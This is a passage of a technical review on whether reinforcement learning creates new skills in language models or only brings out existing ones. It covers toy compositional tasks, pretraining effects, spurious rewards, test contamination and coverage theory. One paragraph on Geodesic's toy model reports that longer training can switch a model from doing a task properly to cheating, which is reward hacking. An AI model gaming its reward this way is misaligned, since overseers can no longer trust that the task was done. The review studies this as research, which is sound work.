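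Part of the gain may have come from RL restoring a habit of handling nested functions that the first training stage had suppressed. Llama had presumably seen many nested functions in ordinary code, but the first stage trained it on 116,000 examples with one function each, which may have taught it to expect a single function. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro classify the answers to three-function problems. Before RL, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting altogether. After RL on pairs, that error disappeared, and mistakes in carrying out a single function became the main cause of failure. However, rejection fine-tuning on pairs should have restored the habit too, and it reached only 15 percent. Testing the original Llama on nested functions with the code in the prompt would help to show whether RL restored an old habit or taught a new skill.

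The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 95, 14 and 18 and a target of 99, one answer is 95 + 18 − 14. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the basics of Countdown as well as on the string functions, then used RL only on combinations of string functions. Its accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from about 17 to 35 percent. With RL on single string functions, accuracy rose only to about 20 percent. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

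According to the preprint's abstract, transfer occurred without any training on compositional problems in the new task. According to the abstract of the 2026 conference version by Yuan and colleagues, it occurred without any RL training on them. The narrower wording is safer because even the smallest Countdown puzzle combines two numbers. The results are average accuracies rather than pass@k, so they don't show whether RL made new puzzles solvable or made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally.

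Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used RL on Countdown itself to separate solving longer problems, which may need only more rounds of a familiar procedure, from arranging steps in a new way, which may be needed even when the problem is no longer than before. Nested functions mix the two. They trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers, and removed every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C. The base models could write expressions of this form, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. After RL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used the pattern correctly, first in three-number puzzles and later in four-number ones.

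In the main runs, which included all the patterns, the models also solved longer puzzles than they had trained on. With 32 attempts, they solved 68 to 75 percent of five-number puzzles and 41 to 45 percent of six-number puzzles. The largest model did only slightly better than the smallest.

Accuracy depended a good deal on how the steps were arranged. To write A/(B − C/D), a model must commit to dividing A before it has written the divisor. When the smallest model answered with a four-number division of this shape, it was correct 61 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent when both sides of the division contained two numbers. The largest model was correct 80 and 91 percent of the time, respectively. An average score can therefore hide that RL has taught some combinations well and others poorly.

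Park and colleagues leave open whether RL uncovered these skills or created them. They discarded unstable runs, and for the largest model they used the checkpoint just before its reward began to fall. Their figures therefore show what RL can do when training goes well, which may be better than its usual results.

### Watching shorter procedures develop

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a 12-layer model from scratch on the rewriting game described earlier, so that there would be no doubt about what pretraining had already taught it. The game has 20 symbols, and each can expand into one, two or three different strings. For example, "a" expands into "qs". No string belongs to more than one symbol, so each expansion can be reversed in only one way. Pretraining showed the model long chains of single expansions and contractions. In RL, the model had to contract a string back to a target symbol.

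The problems are difficult because the output is limited to 256 tokens. At level 1, a solution that takes one ordinary step at a time fits within the limit. Each higher level needs one more step, so at level 5 an ordinary solution is four steps too long. RL used only levels 1 to 3, with 60 percent of its problems from level 1. Before RL, with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the model solved 10 of 16 test problems at level 1, three at level 2 and one at level 3. The 32 hardest problems mentioned earlier are from levels 4 and 5. The model could solve them only after RL, although it had never trained on those levels.

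It did this with the compressed steps described earlier, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call macros, and with steps that carried out several independent contractions at once. The reward didn't depend on whether each step was valid, so the model could have earned it with invalid shortcuts. The rules of the game are fully known, so Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step, and they found that RL still kept invalid shortcuts rare.

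The new steps, called macros, took a long time to appear. For roughly the first 5,000 iterations, successful solutions consisted mostly of ordinary steps. Macros then became more common and overtook ordinary contractions by about iteration 12,500. The model discovered new macros fastest around iteration 10,000, and by the end most of the macros it used were ones it had found earlier. If the experiment had stopped at iteration 4,000, its results would have looked like good evidence that RL only strengthens existing behaviour.

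Rejection fine-tuning showed the opposite pattern, improving faster at first and then levelling off. It also produced many shortcuts, but a large share were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to how each method treats failures. Rejection fine-tuning copies everything in a successful attempt, including an invalid step that happened to do no harm. GRPO compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem, so it can discourage a step that appears more often in the failures.

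The base model might have solved some of the hard problems one step at a time with a longer output limit. The gain under a fixed limit still matters in practice, because users and developers also limit how long a model may work.

The symbols in the game are arbitrary, so the model could have memorised a list of useful replacements. To test whether RL can teach a more general operation, Abdulsalam and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, simplify Boolean circuits, which compute with true and false values. They replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens, taught the model what each token does, and showed it how to remove one gate at a time. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer and limiting the output to 128 tokens.

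Before GRPO, with 1,024 attempts at each circuit, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit but rarely solved circuits that exceeded it. After GRPO, with 16 attempts at each, it solved 27 of the 40 circuits that required one step of compression, 20 of the 40 that required two, 6 of the 40 that required three, and 4 of the 40 that required four. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro, and a separate check found no invalid steps in them. RL extended what the model could do here, but the model still failed on most of the harder circuits.

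The macros worked with new variable names, so the model hadn't just memorised strings. "Exclusive or" (⊕) is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so Y ⊕ Y is always false and X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) simplifies to X. The model applied this rule correctly in all 20 test circuits where it was relevant. It also applied a rule it had never needed during training, X or (Y ⊕ Y) → X, in seven of nine circuits. But it never used the absorption rule, (X and Y) or X → X, in the 11 circuits where it would have worked.

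The absorption rule is standard in textbooks, so it was probably in Qwen's pretraining data. If RL had only helped Qwen use general knowledge of Boolean algebra it already had, we might expect it to use this rule too. But it used only three rules, all of which remove an expression whose value never changes, so the new skill stayed close to what RL had rewarded. This is weak evidence that Qwen learned the skill during RL rather than retrieving it from pretraining. It is weak because renaming the gates may have made some textbook knowledge harder to use.

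### What a model needs before RL begins

In the rewriting game, pretraining determined whether macros appeared. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied a weight, ρ, that made contractions more likely whenever the data generator could choose one. If a string allows three expansions and one contraction that would otherwise be equally likely, the probability of a contraction is ρ/(3 + ρ), which is 1/4 when ρ is 1 and 4/7 when ρ is 4. A higher ρ produces more contractions and makes it more likely that one will follow another.

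To separate the effect of frequent contractions from that of unbroken chains, Abdulsalam and colleagues built a control dataset in which contractions were about as common as with ρ = 2 but formed fewer unbroken chains. A model pretrained on this dataset behaved during RL much like the model with ρ = 1 and, unlike the model with ρ = 2, didn't develop macros. Frequent contractions in the pretraining data were therefore not enough; they also had to occur one after another, as part of a longer reduction that RL could then compress. Models with a low ρ never developed macros reliably in these runs, but longer runs might have changed this.

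Qu proposes two measurements that a developer could take before RL. Full-solution support, defined earlier, concerns complete solutions. Primitive coverage is how well the model carries out each necessary step when someone tells it which step to take and gives it the correct input. If q_j is the probability that the model carries out step j correctly, its coverage for a problem is

c = min_j q_j.

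The formula takes the lowest value because one unreliable step can ruin the whole solution. A model that always gets F right but gets G right only a fifth of the time has a coverage of 0.2.

Qu uses the two measurements to describe three situations:

- In the amplification regime, both support and coverage are high. RL makes existing solutions more reliable, so pass@1 rises more than pass@k at large k.
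- In the composition-limited regime, coverage is high but support is low. The model knows the steps but seldom puts them together. RL can help if the model occasionally succeeds. Otherwise, it needs worked examples of combinations, easier problems to begin with, or rewards for intermediate steps.
- In the acquisition-limited regime, both are low. The model probably needs supervised training on the missing steps before RL can do much.

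If support is high but coverage is low, Qu doubts the measurements. The model may be solving the problem in a way that the list of primitives doesn't include, or it may have memorised the answers. These boundaries are gradual, and the cut-off points depend on the task and the training budget.

To test the framework, Qu used the two string operations F and G described earlier. Each problem combined two to four operations, including both F and G, and a solution earned a reward only if every intermediate string was correct. Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised training, let each make 64 attempts per problem on 150 test problems, and then ran GRPO three times from each starting point. The table shows pass@64 before RL and the average over the three runs after RL.

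| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.033 → 0.376 | 0.020 → 0.242 | 0.093 → 0.551 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.500 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 0.180 → 0.482 | 0.633 → 0.991 | 0.073 → 0.322 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 0.893 → 1.000 | 0.987 → 0.998 | 0.533 → 0.971 |

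Support before RL predicted the outcome for 17 of the 18 models. All nine that had solved at least one test problem improved, and eight of the nine that had solved none stayed at zero. The exception was Gemma after separate training on F and G, whose pass@1 rose from 0 to 0.476. Qu later found in the training logs that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. This rare ability had not shown up on the test problems, but it was apparently enough for RL to build on.

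This explanation is plausible, but Qu found it only after seeing the result and doesn't report the same count for the two Qwen models. If those models had also solved a few training prompts, rare successes alone couldn't explain why only Gemma improved.

After RL, Gemma's pass@1 of 0.476 was almost as high as its pass@64 of 0.500, so extra attempts hardly helped. In any given run, it must have solved some problems nearly every time and the others almost never. It may have mastered certain combinations and not others, or it may have learned in some of the three runs and failed in the rest. The average doesn't show which happened, and a developer would want to know before relying on the result.

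Coverage was a much poorer guide to whether a model would improve during RL. After separate training on F and G, all three models carried out both operations almost perfectly, yet only one improved. The three models that learned F and then saw 300 combinations were nearly always wrong when asked to apply G alone, but all of them improved. They must have been able to use G within some complete solutions, since the problems require it. A model can therefore fail a test of a skill in isolation even though it can use that skill in context.

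This doesn't make coverage irrelevant. With 100 examples of combinations, all three models began to solve some problems, but only if they had already learned G separately. Knowing the primitives seems to have made the examples more useful, which gave RL some successes to reward. But Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that measuring coverage improves the prediction once we know a model's support.

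### Where the experiments agree and conflict

In the string, rewriting and circuit experiments, RL began with a model that could already solve some easier, related problems. Llama could often solve pairs of functions given enough attempts, and the rewriting model could solve many level 1 problems. After RL, both models solved problems that they had rarely or never solved before. None of the experiments shows RL teaching a model a primitive that it lacked. Qu's models that knew only F stayed at zero, and Yuan and colleagues leave open whether RL could teach single functions and their combinations together.

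The clearest conflict is over whether knowing the primitives is enough. Yuan and colleagues conclude that it is "a sufficient condition for RL to unlock compositional capabilities". But two of Qu's models knew both primitives and learned nothing, so the claim is too strong as a general rule. The most likely reason for the difference is that Llama already solved many pairs before RL, while the two Qwen models solved no test problems. Llama is also several times larger, trained for about 600 steps rather than 150, and was rewarded only for the final string, all of which could also have contributed. Varying only the base model's success rate would show whether it explains the difference.

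Researchers also disagree about what counts as composition. Park and colleagues object that problems with more nested functions may only require more steps of the same procedure. By this standard, their own held-out pattern is better evidence of a new combination than Llama's progress from two functions to four. The macros in the rewriting game differ from both, since they shorten a known procedure. I would not treat the three results as confirming a single ability to compose.

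The rewriting model and Gemma both went from solving none of a set of test problems to solving many of them after being rewarded on other problems. Someone who tests models for dangerous skills therefore needs to check the problems that will be in the training run as well as the hardest ones.

The researchers are fairly cautious about generalizing their results. Yuan and colleagues point out that the skills in real reasoning are harder to separate than string functions. Qu adds that coverage is hard to define for natural problems, which can have several valid solutions made of different steps, and offers no principled way to choose the cut-off points between regimes. Abdulsalam and colleagues don't claim that their results describe large language models in general, and they treat the failure on the absorption rule as a limit on how far the macros transfer.

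Park and colleagues also studied a more realistic task, proofs in the formal language Lean, using an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Among proofs that split into two parts, 29 percent of the RL-trained model's proofs left most of the work for the second part, compared with 35 percent in the data used for supervised training before RL. This fits their finding in Countdown that such arrangements were the hardest to learn. But the developers had not released the model as it stood before RL, so the researchers had to use its training data for the comparison, and some of the difference may have arisen before RL began.

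## What the pretrained model already contains

Someone who pretrains a small model on a single rewriting game can list everything the model has seen, but nobody can do this for *K2-Horizon*, which was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of text. A search would find exact copies of a problem but could miss the same method described in different words, and outsiders often have no text to search. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers of the Qwen models, which many RL experiments use, have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in the pretraining data.

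The hardest difference to remove between a toy run and a frontier run is what the pretrained model already contains. A laboratory can make a toy run longer or add tools to it, but it can't find out what a frontier model lacks by training a small one.

The breadth of pretraining can also make toy results misleading in either direction. A model that knows more primitives can combine them in more ways. The 25 string functions that Yuan and colleagues taught Llama form 625 ordered pairs, while 2,500 functions would form 6.25 million. RL might therefore build things in a broad model that it couldn't build in a toy one, so a toy failure may lead us to underestimate what RL can do in a frontier model. But web text also contains many ready-made combinations. If a frontier model began to use a shortcut like the macros in the rewriting game, the shortcut might have come from a textbook in its pretraining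 data, and RL would only have made it more common. A toy success may therefore lead us to overestimate how much of a frontier model's behaviour is new.

### Pretraining a model on known problems

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided the uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by generating all the pretraining data themselves. Their program generates a network of quantities linked by arithmetic, then turns it into a word problem about a zoo, a school system or a film festival. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every required step and the final answer were right.

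Given 128 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved nearly all the problems with 2 to 10 operations, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on about 200,000 samples from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems like those in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which was already near its maximum. On harder problems, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 percent. The gains were most consistent when RL used problems with 11 to 14 operations, a range Zhang and colleagues call the model's "edge of competence". When RL used only familiar problems, or only problems with 17 to 20 operations, the reward stayed flat.

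Experiments on the same pretrained model can therefore support either side of the debate, depending on which problems the experimenter picks. Zhang and colleagues, like Yuan and colleagues, think this is why other studies disagree. Nobody knows where the edge lies for each of a frontier model's skills. A training run with thousands of kinds of task probably includes some problems near the edge, even if the typical problem is too easy or too hard.

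Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of a topic a model must see in pretraining before RL can carry its skill over to that topic. The pretraining data consisted mostly of zoo problems of every difficulty, plus a small share of school problems with only two operations. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, with up to 20 operations. When school problems made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, RL failed to carry the model's skill over to them. When they made up 1 percent, RL succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations, and the largest gain in pass@128 was 60 percent.

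The share of pretraining that a topic needs could be anywhere between 0.1 and 1 percent, because Zhang and colleagues tested only 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. It also depends on which examples of the topic are included. In another experiment, school problems again made up only 0.1 percent of pretraining but came in every difficulty, and the skill carried over to them even when RL used only zoo problems.

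The experiment also can't show whether a topic's share of the corpus matters or its total number of tokens, because every pretraining corpus was the same size. One percent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens. If the share matters, a topic would need 151 billion tokens in a corpus the size of *K2-Horizon*'s, and few topics can have that many. If the total matters, a topic would need only 100 million tokens, less than 0.001 percent of that corpus, and web text would hold enough material for RL to extend a great many skills.

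RL can also look less effective because pretraining has already taught the model most of the skill. When Zhang and colleagues increased the share of harder problems in pretraining, the models became better both before and after RL, but beyond a certain point RL added less. RL added the most when harder problems made up about 20 percent of pretraining, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points.

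### The effect of mid-training

Frontier developers usually add mid-training before RL, so Zhang and colleagues compared several ways to divide a fixed amount of compute between the two. A combination beat RL alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest problems. Their mid-training consisted of additional worked solutions, about four fifths of them with 11 to 14 operations, so the model could imitate some of what it would otherwise have had to find by trial and error. But when the budget was equivalent to 8.4 billion training tokens or more, RL alone gave the best pass@128 on the hardest problems.

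It is less clear whether mid-training also increases what RL can add to a large model. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a mid-trained model scored 63.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while a model without mid-training scored 61.2 percent. After 20 steps of RL, they scored 63.0 and 60.4 percent. The mid-trained model stayed ahead, but neither model improved, and according to the paper, 20 steps are too few to measure a gain from RL.

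A higher score before RL doesn't guarantee a higher score after it either. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 124-million-parameter models on reasoning puzzles. The reference model, trained in the usual separate stages, was more accurate before RL than any model that had received mid-training data during pretraining, but the best of these mixed models was more accurate after RL. Most of the mixed models also continued to receive mid-training data during RL, so mixing the data into pretraining may explain only part of the difference.

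### The same RL method on different base models

Zhao and colleagues pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on general mathematical text and various mixtures of three datasets of solved problems, each with a recognisable style. TinyGSM contains solutions written as short programs, OpenMathInstruct1 contains programs in another style, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary English. The researchers then used RL to reward correct answers to GSM8K questions and observed which style the models still used afterwards.

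During the first pass through the questions, the smaller model trained on all three datasets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM style and made most of its gain in accuracy. Pass@64 fell slightly by the end, as we would expect if RL had concentrated the model's attempts on one approach.

The style that survived RL was hard to predict from the base model's output. Before RL, one small model wrote 62 percent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28 percent in the TinyGSM style, but RL made it use TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the base model wrote a similar mix of solutions, but this time RL made it use OpenMathInstruct1, and it ended up less accurate.

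Model size also changed the outcome. After pretraining on the same three datasets, the 1-billion-parameter model switched to ordinary English, which had been its rarest style before RL and was less accurate at that point than TinyGSM. One style took over in both the small and large models, but it wasn't the same style, even though the larger model was only about seven times the size of the smaller one. So even when the general pattern from a toy run holds in a larger model, the specific result may not.

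Besides selecting a style, RL improved accuracy on problems outside its training set. After RL on only GSM8K questions, a large model whose pretraining included TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 improved from 33.4 to 43.6 percent on the harder MATH-500. One with only TinyGSM improved from 4.8 to 9.6 percent. OpenMathInstruct2 contains synthetic problems modelled on the kind of mathematics in MATH-500, so the larger gain may have depended on that pretraining data.

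Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, held the architecture fixed and varied how much pretraining came before RL. They saved checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model during pretraining on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics. After 4 billion tokens, RL already raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 percent. But between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and the 18 percent figure excludes those runs.

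A model with a low starting score can also fail to improve with training. The 135-million-parameter model in *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) initially solved 24 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, or 1.8 percent. After GRPO it solved 21, and after a run that allowed longer answers it solved 16. The write-up suggests that successes were too rare to learn from, but also mentions the training settings and answer extraction as possible causes.

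Bansal and colleagues found that adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to a model's pretraining substantially increased how much RL improved its score on MATH. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, scored higher than the original both before and after RL, but RL did not improve its score by more.

The stages before RL also affected whether RL seemed to create new abilities. When Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to pretrained checkpoints, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When they first fine-tuned the model on one worked solution per problem, RL still raised pass@1, but pass@32 fell. They conclude that the supervised stage, rather than RL itself, may narrow a model's range of solutions. However, part of the rise in pass@32 could come from better formatting, because RL also rewarded the required format, whereas the pretrained checkpoints had to pick it up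 from eight examples in the prompt.

RL can also add nothing because the model is already too good at the training problems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes RL on language models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. RL raised the test score from 35.3 to 47.3 when it started from a checkpoint that succeeded on about 30 percent of its GSM8K attempts. The score went from 55.7 to 55.2, a change within measurement error, when RL started from a mid-trained checkpoint that already succeeded on about 77 percent of its MATH attempts. Many groups of those attempts were all or nearly all correct, which left GRPO with little to compare. The two runs used different tasks, so mid-training may not be the only reason for the contrast. Still, RL could fail to improve a frontier model for this reason, which is the opposite of why it fails to improve a toy model that never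 succeeds.

### Spurious rewards: a finding that did not transfer

The conference abstract of *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught the model any. Nearly three quarters of the usual gain apparently needed no feedback about which answers were right.

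Random rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. Anyone who had tested only Qwen might have concluded that RL on mathematics mostly brings out what a model already knows. That conclusion would have been doubtful even for other open models, before anyone tried to extend it to a frontier system.

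Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to a behaviour learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python-like code in its reasoning without running it, and solutions with such code tend to be more accurate. The share of answers containing it rose from 65 to over 90 percent during training with spurious rewards. Shao and colleagues think GRPO reinforces existing behaviours because it limits how much an update can raise or lower a token's probability.

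Suppose the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12, but a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. Both tokens can reach their lower limits. Random rewards push each token's probability up as often as down, but for the common token, the limits restrict only the downward pushes, so its probability can rise on average.

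Other researchers suspect that Qwen had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment that gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. On a test free of this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of working them out. If so, the 21.4-point gain is evidence that training elicited mostly memorized answers rather than mathematical ability.

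*Checking the Checkers* also reports a rival argument that the limits on updates have too small an effect to explain the gain, and that stronger models from other families can benefit from random rewards too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that such updates mainly change how varied a model's outputs are, and warns that Qwen-Math's starting score can shift substantially with the prompt format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related concern after comparing the scores in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. If a paper understates the starting score, a better prompt may have been enough to produce some of the apparent gain from RL.

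The contrast between Qwen and OLMo under random rewards may not really be a difference between model families, because the effect also depends on the stage of training and the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied random rewards to two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from after mid-training. The mid-trained version changed more, even when both trained on identical attempts. In another test, the prompts contained random tokens instead of problems, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

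Shao and colleagues recommend testing several model families and including random rewards as a control. This control would be especially useful with a planted skill, because if a supposedly absent skill improves under random rewards, either the base model already had it or the test is measuring something else, such as formatting.

### What the theories assume about pretraining

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically how RL can produce a sudden improvement from rare examples in pretraining, in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. Their model reads d numbers, each +1 or −1, and must give their product. Most training examples show only the answer, but a share p of the examples also show the running product after each number. Answer-only examples are very hard to learn from, because changing any one number flips the answer. Examples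 with the running product are easy to learn from, because each step only multiplies the previous product by one new number.

After enough pretraining, the model is right whenever it writes a long solution and guesses whenever it writes a short one. It writes long solutions about as often as they appeared in the data, so the accuracy of a randomly sampled answer is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × ½ = (1 + p)/2.

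If p is 0.25, the accuracy is 62.5 percent. But if the model always takes the most likely next token, it writes a short solution whenever p is below one third, and its accuracy is 50 percent.

RL helps because long solutions succeed more often than short ones. If p is the share of long solutions among all attempts, their share among successful attempts is p divided by (1 + p)/2, or 2p/(1 + p). A share of 0.25 becomes 0.4. If the model learns to match that share, the next round raises it to about 0.57, and the odds of a long solution double each round. Starting from one long solution in 1,000, the share would pass one third after nine rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified linear model. In their experiments with d = 50, small transformers were still at chance after millions of pretraining examples but reached 100 percent accuracy after a few RL updates.

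The theory assumes that the pretraining data already contain correct and complete demonstrations, even if they are rare. Tsilivis and colleagues consider this a natural way to think of internet-scale text. On that assumption, RL only has to make the method common, not discover it. The theory therefore shows how elicitation can produce a dramatic gain, but it doesn't cover what RL does when the demonstrations are missing, since p is then zero and doubling the odds leaves it at zero.

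It also shows that a test can easily miss such an ability. If p is 0.001, the model's accuracy before RL is 50.05 percent, which no reasonable test could distinguish from guessing. But someone who read 1,000 of its answers would expect to find one long, correct solution.

Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, uses an even simpler model to study how the starting point affects RL. The model chooses among three actions, and each action's probability depends on an adjustable score, θ. In each update, the score of action i changes in proportion to

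π_i (r_i − r̄),

where π_i is the action's probability, r_i its reward and r̄ the average reward. Suppose two actions earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, while the third earns nothing. The average reward is 0.3, so the two scores rise in proportion to 0.14 and 0.07. The action that began as the likelier of the two pulls further ahead with every update, though both are equally good.

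Geodesic also considers a model that can either do a task properly, which works 80 percent of the time, or cheat, which always works. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the model first learns to do the task properly, then switches to cheating with enough further training. A short run could therefore suggest that RL had preserved a good habit, even though a longer run would remove it.

This model assumes that every action is available from the beginning and earns a fixed reward. RL can't add a fourth action, so the model can't test whether RL creates new behaviors. The fixed rewards also conflict with a result in *Echo Chamber*. In the version without random sampling, an action that starts out both rarer and less rewarding than the best one can only fall further behind it. But in *Echo Chamber*, ordinary English took over in the large model despite starting as its rarest style and being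 less accurate than TinyGSM. One possible reason is that training improved the English solutions faster, which a model with fixed rewards leaves out. Geodesic acknowledges that its toy models don't prove the same effects occur in language models.

### Planting something absent from a broad model

Experimenters who want to plant a skill in a broadly pretrained model often invent an operation, but it is hard to invent one that the model hasn't already seen under another name. Qu's function F, for example, rotates a string, which any model that has read much code has seen before. RL might only need to connect the unfamiliar name to the familiar operation. The Boolean gates that Abdulsalam and colleagues renamed have the same problem.

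For a stricter test, the experimenter could invent an operation on two digits by drawing a random answer from 0 to 9 for each of the 100 possible pairs. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible answer tables, so existing text is unlikely to contain the right one. The base model should score about 10 percent by guessing, which gives RL enough correct answers to reward. The table could still leak if worked examples in the prompt revealed some of its entries, or if the experimenter made it more regular than a random table, for instance by giving both orders of a pair the same answer.

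Fictional facts have similar weaknesses. If an experimenter invents a country and its capital, the sound of the country's name may hint at the capital's. If another language model invents the facts, it may choose names that the tested model would also guess. Drawing the answers at random after pretraining avoids both problems. Later models may be trained on the published answers, so each new model needs a fresh draw. The answers must also be guessable, so that RL has some successes to reinforce. A model choosing among four capitals will be right about one time in four, but it will almost never guess a random six-digit number.

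Removing duplicates from the training data is not enough to prevent leaks. Zhang and colleagues removed every exact copy of a problem, but zoo and school problems can still share the same underlying calculation, and the model's skill carried over between them. Their experiment was designed to study this transfer, but in a planted-skill experiment it would be a leak. A broadly trained model has far more related material to draw on, and a fictional world, with its own people, places and rules, would resemble that material in many more ways than a single table would.

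An experimenter could check for leaks by drawing two random tables and training a separate copy of the model on each. Before RL, neither copy should beat chance on either table. After RL, each copy should do well only on the table it was trained on. If a copy also improved on the other table, either it learned something more general than the planted answers or the test was flawed.

Passing this check would show that RL had taught the model the answers in the table, but not how to apply an operation to two digits, which the model could already do. The skills that worry safety evaluators, such as finding flaws in software, depend on methods that appear throughout ordinary text, while a random table has no such structure. An experimenter can make a skill more realistic by giving it more structure, but then it is harder to rule out that pretraining had already taught part of it.

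## Sampling budget, run length and model size

RL on a random table produces plenty of correct guesses to reinforce, but attempts at a skill that takes many correct steps may succeed far less often. Whether RL has any successes to learn from then depends on the number of attempts in the run.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

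Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success. A small run of 1,000 updates with 128 attempts each makes 128,000 attempts and has about a 12 percent chance of finding at least one success. A run with 100 million attempts would find about 100. Researchers who did only the small run would probably report that RL couldn't teach the skill, even if the large run taught it with the same model, reward and algorithm.

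N includes only attempts at problems where the skill could appear. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 7,400 steps. At their standard batch of 768 attempts, that would be about 5.7 million attempts, or only about 110 for each of some 52,000 mathematics problems. If only one of those problems required the one-in-a-million skill, the skill would have roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of appearing during the run.

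The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays fixed, but training constantly changes p. If practice on easier problems raised p tenfold halfway through the small run, the chance of a success would rise from 12 to about 50 percent. If training instead made the model's answers less varied and p fell tenfold at that point, the chance would be about 7 percent. In the rewriting game, macros became common only after thousands of iterations, which shows how far a long run can move a model from its starting point.

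A single success may still change very little. Suppose that one update can raise a token's probability to at most 1.2 times its old value, as in the earlier example of GRPO's limits. If a solution depends on one decisive token with a probability of one in a million, a success raises that to at most 1.2 in a million, and the model will need about 800,000 more attempts, on average, to succeed again. If the solution instead depends on 20 choices, each with a probability of 0.5, its overall probability is also about one in a million. But raising each of those probabilities to 0.6 makes the whole solution 38 times as likely, or about 1 in 27,000.

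This is a best case, because an update rarely reaches the limit on every token and updates from other problems may undo some of the gain. It may still help explain why RL in small experiments combined steps the model already knew but never taught it a missing one. It also fits Qu's explanation for Gemma, in which a few solved training prompts were apparently enough to start learning.

### What the theory of coverage proves

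Theorists describe the base model's chance of producing good answers as its coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by comparing the base model with π*, the best model that RL could reach:

C = the largest value of π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x) over all prompts x and responses y.

C is roughly the number of responses one would have to draw from the base model before a good one appeared by chance. If the best model writes a certain proof half the time and the base model writes it once in a million attempts, C is at least 500,000.

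Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in their framework must sample from the model at least about

min{C, exp(R_max/β)}

times, where R_max is the largest possible reward and β sets the penalty for moving away from the base model. With a maximum reward of 1 and a β of 0.05, the second term is about 485 million. Poor coverage therefore makes RL expensive to run, however clever the algorithm.

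The number of graded answers can be much smaller. An algorithm that deliberately looks for informative answers can learn from a number of grades that doesn't depend on C. Common methods instead sample answers from the current model until one succeeds, so they need many samples and many grades. Better exploration could therefore reduce the grading a frontier run needs, but in this framework it can't remove the computation needed for searching.

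The proofs cover a simplified model in which training adjusts weights on top of fixed features, much like training only the last layer of a network. The theorem limits how efficiently RL can find good answers. Because the model rules out new internal features by assumption, the theorem can't show whether RL creates them in a full network.

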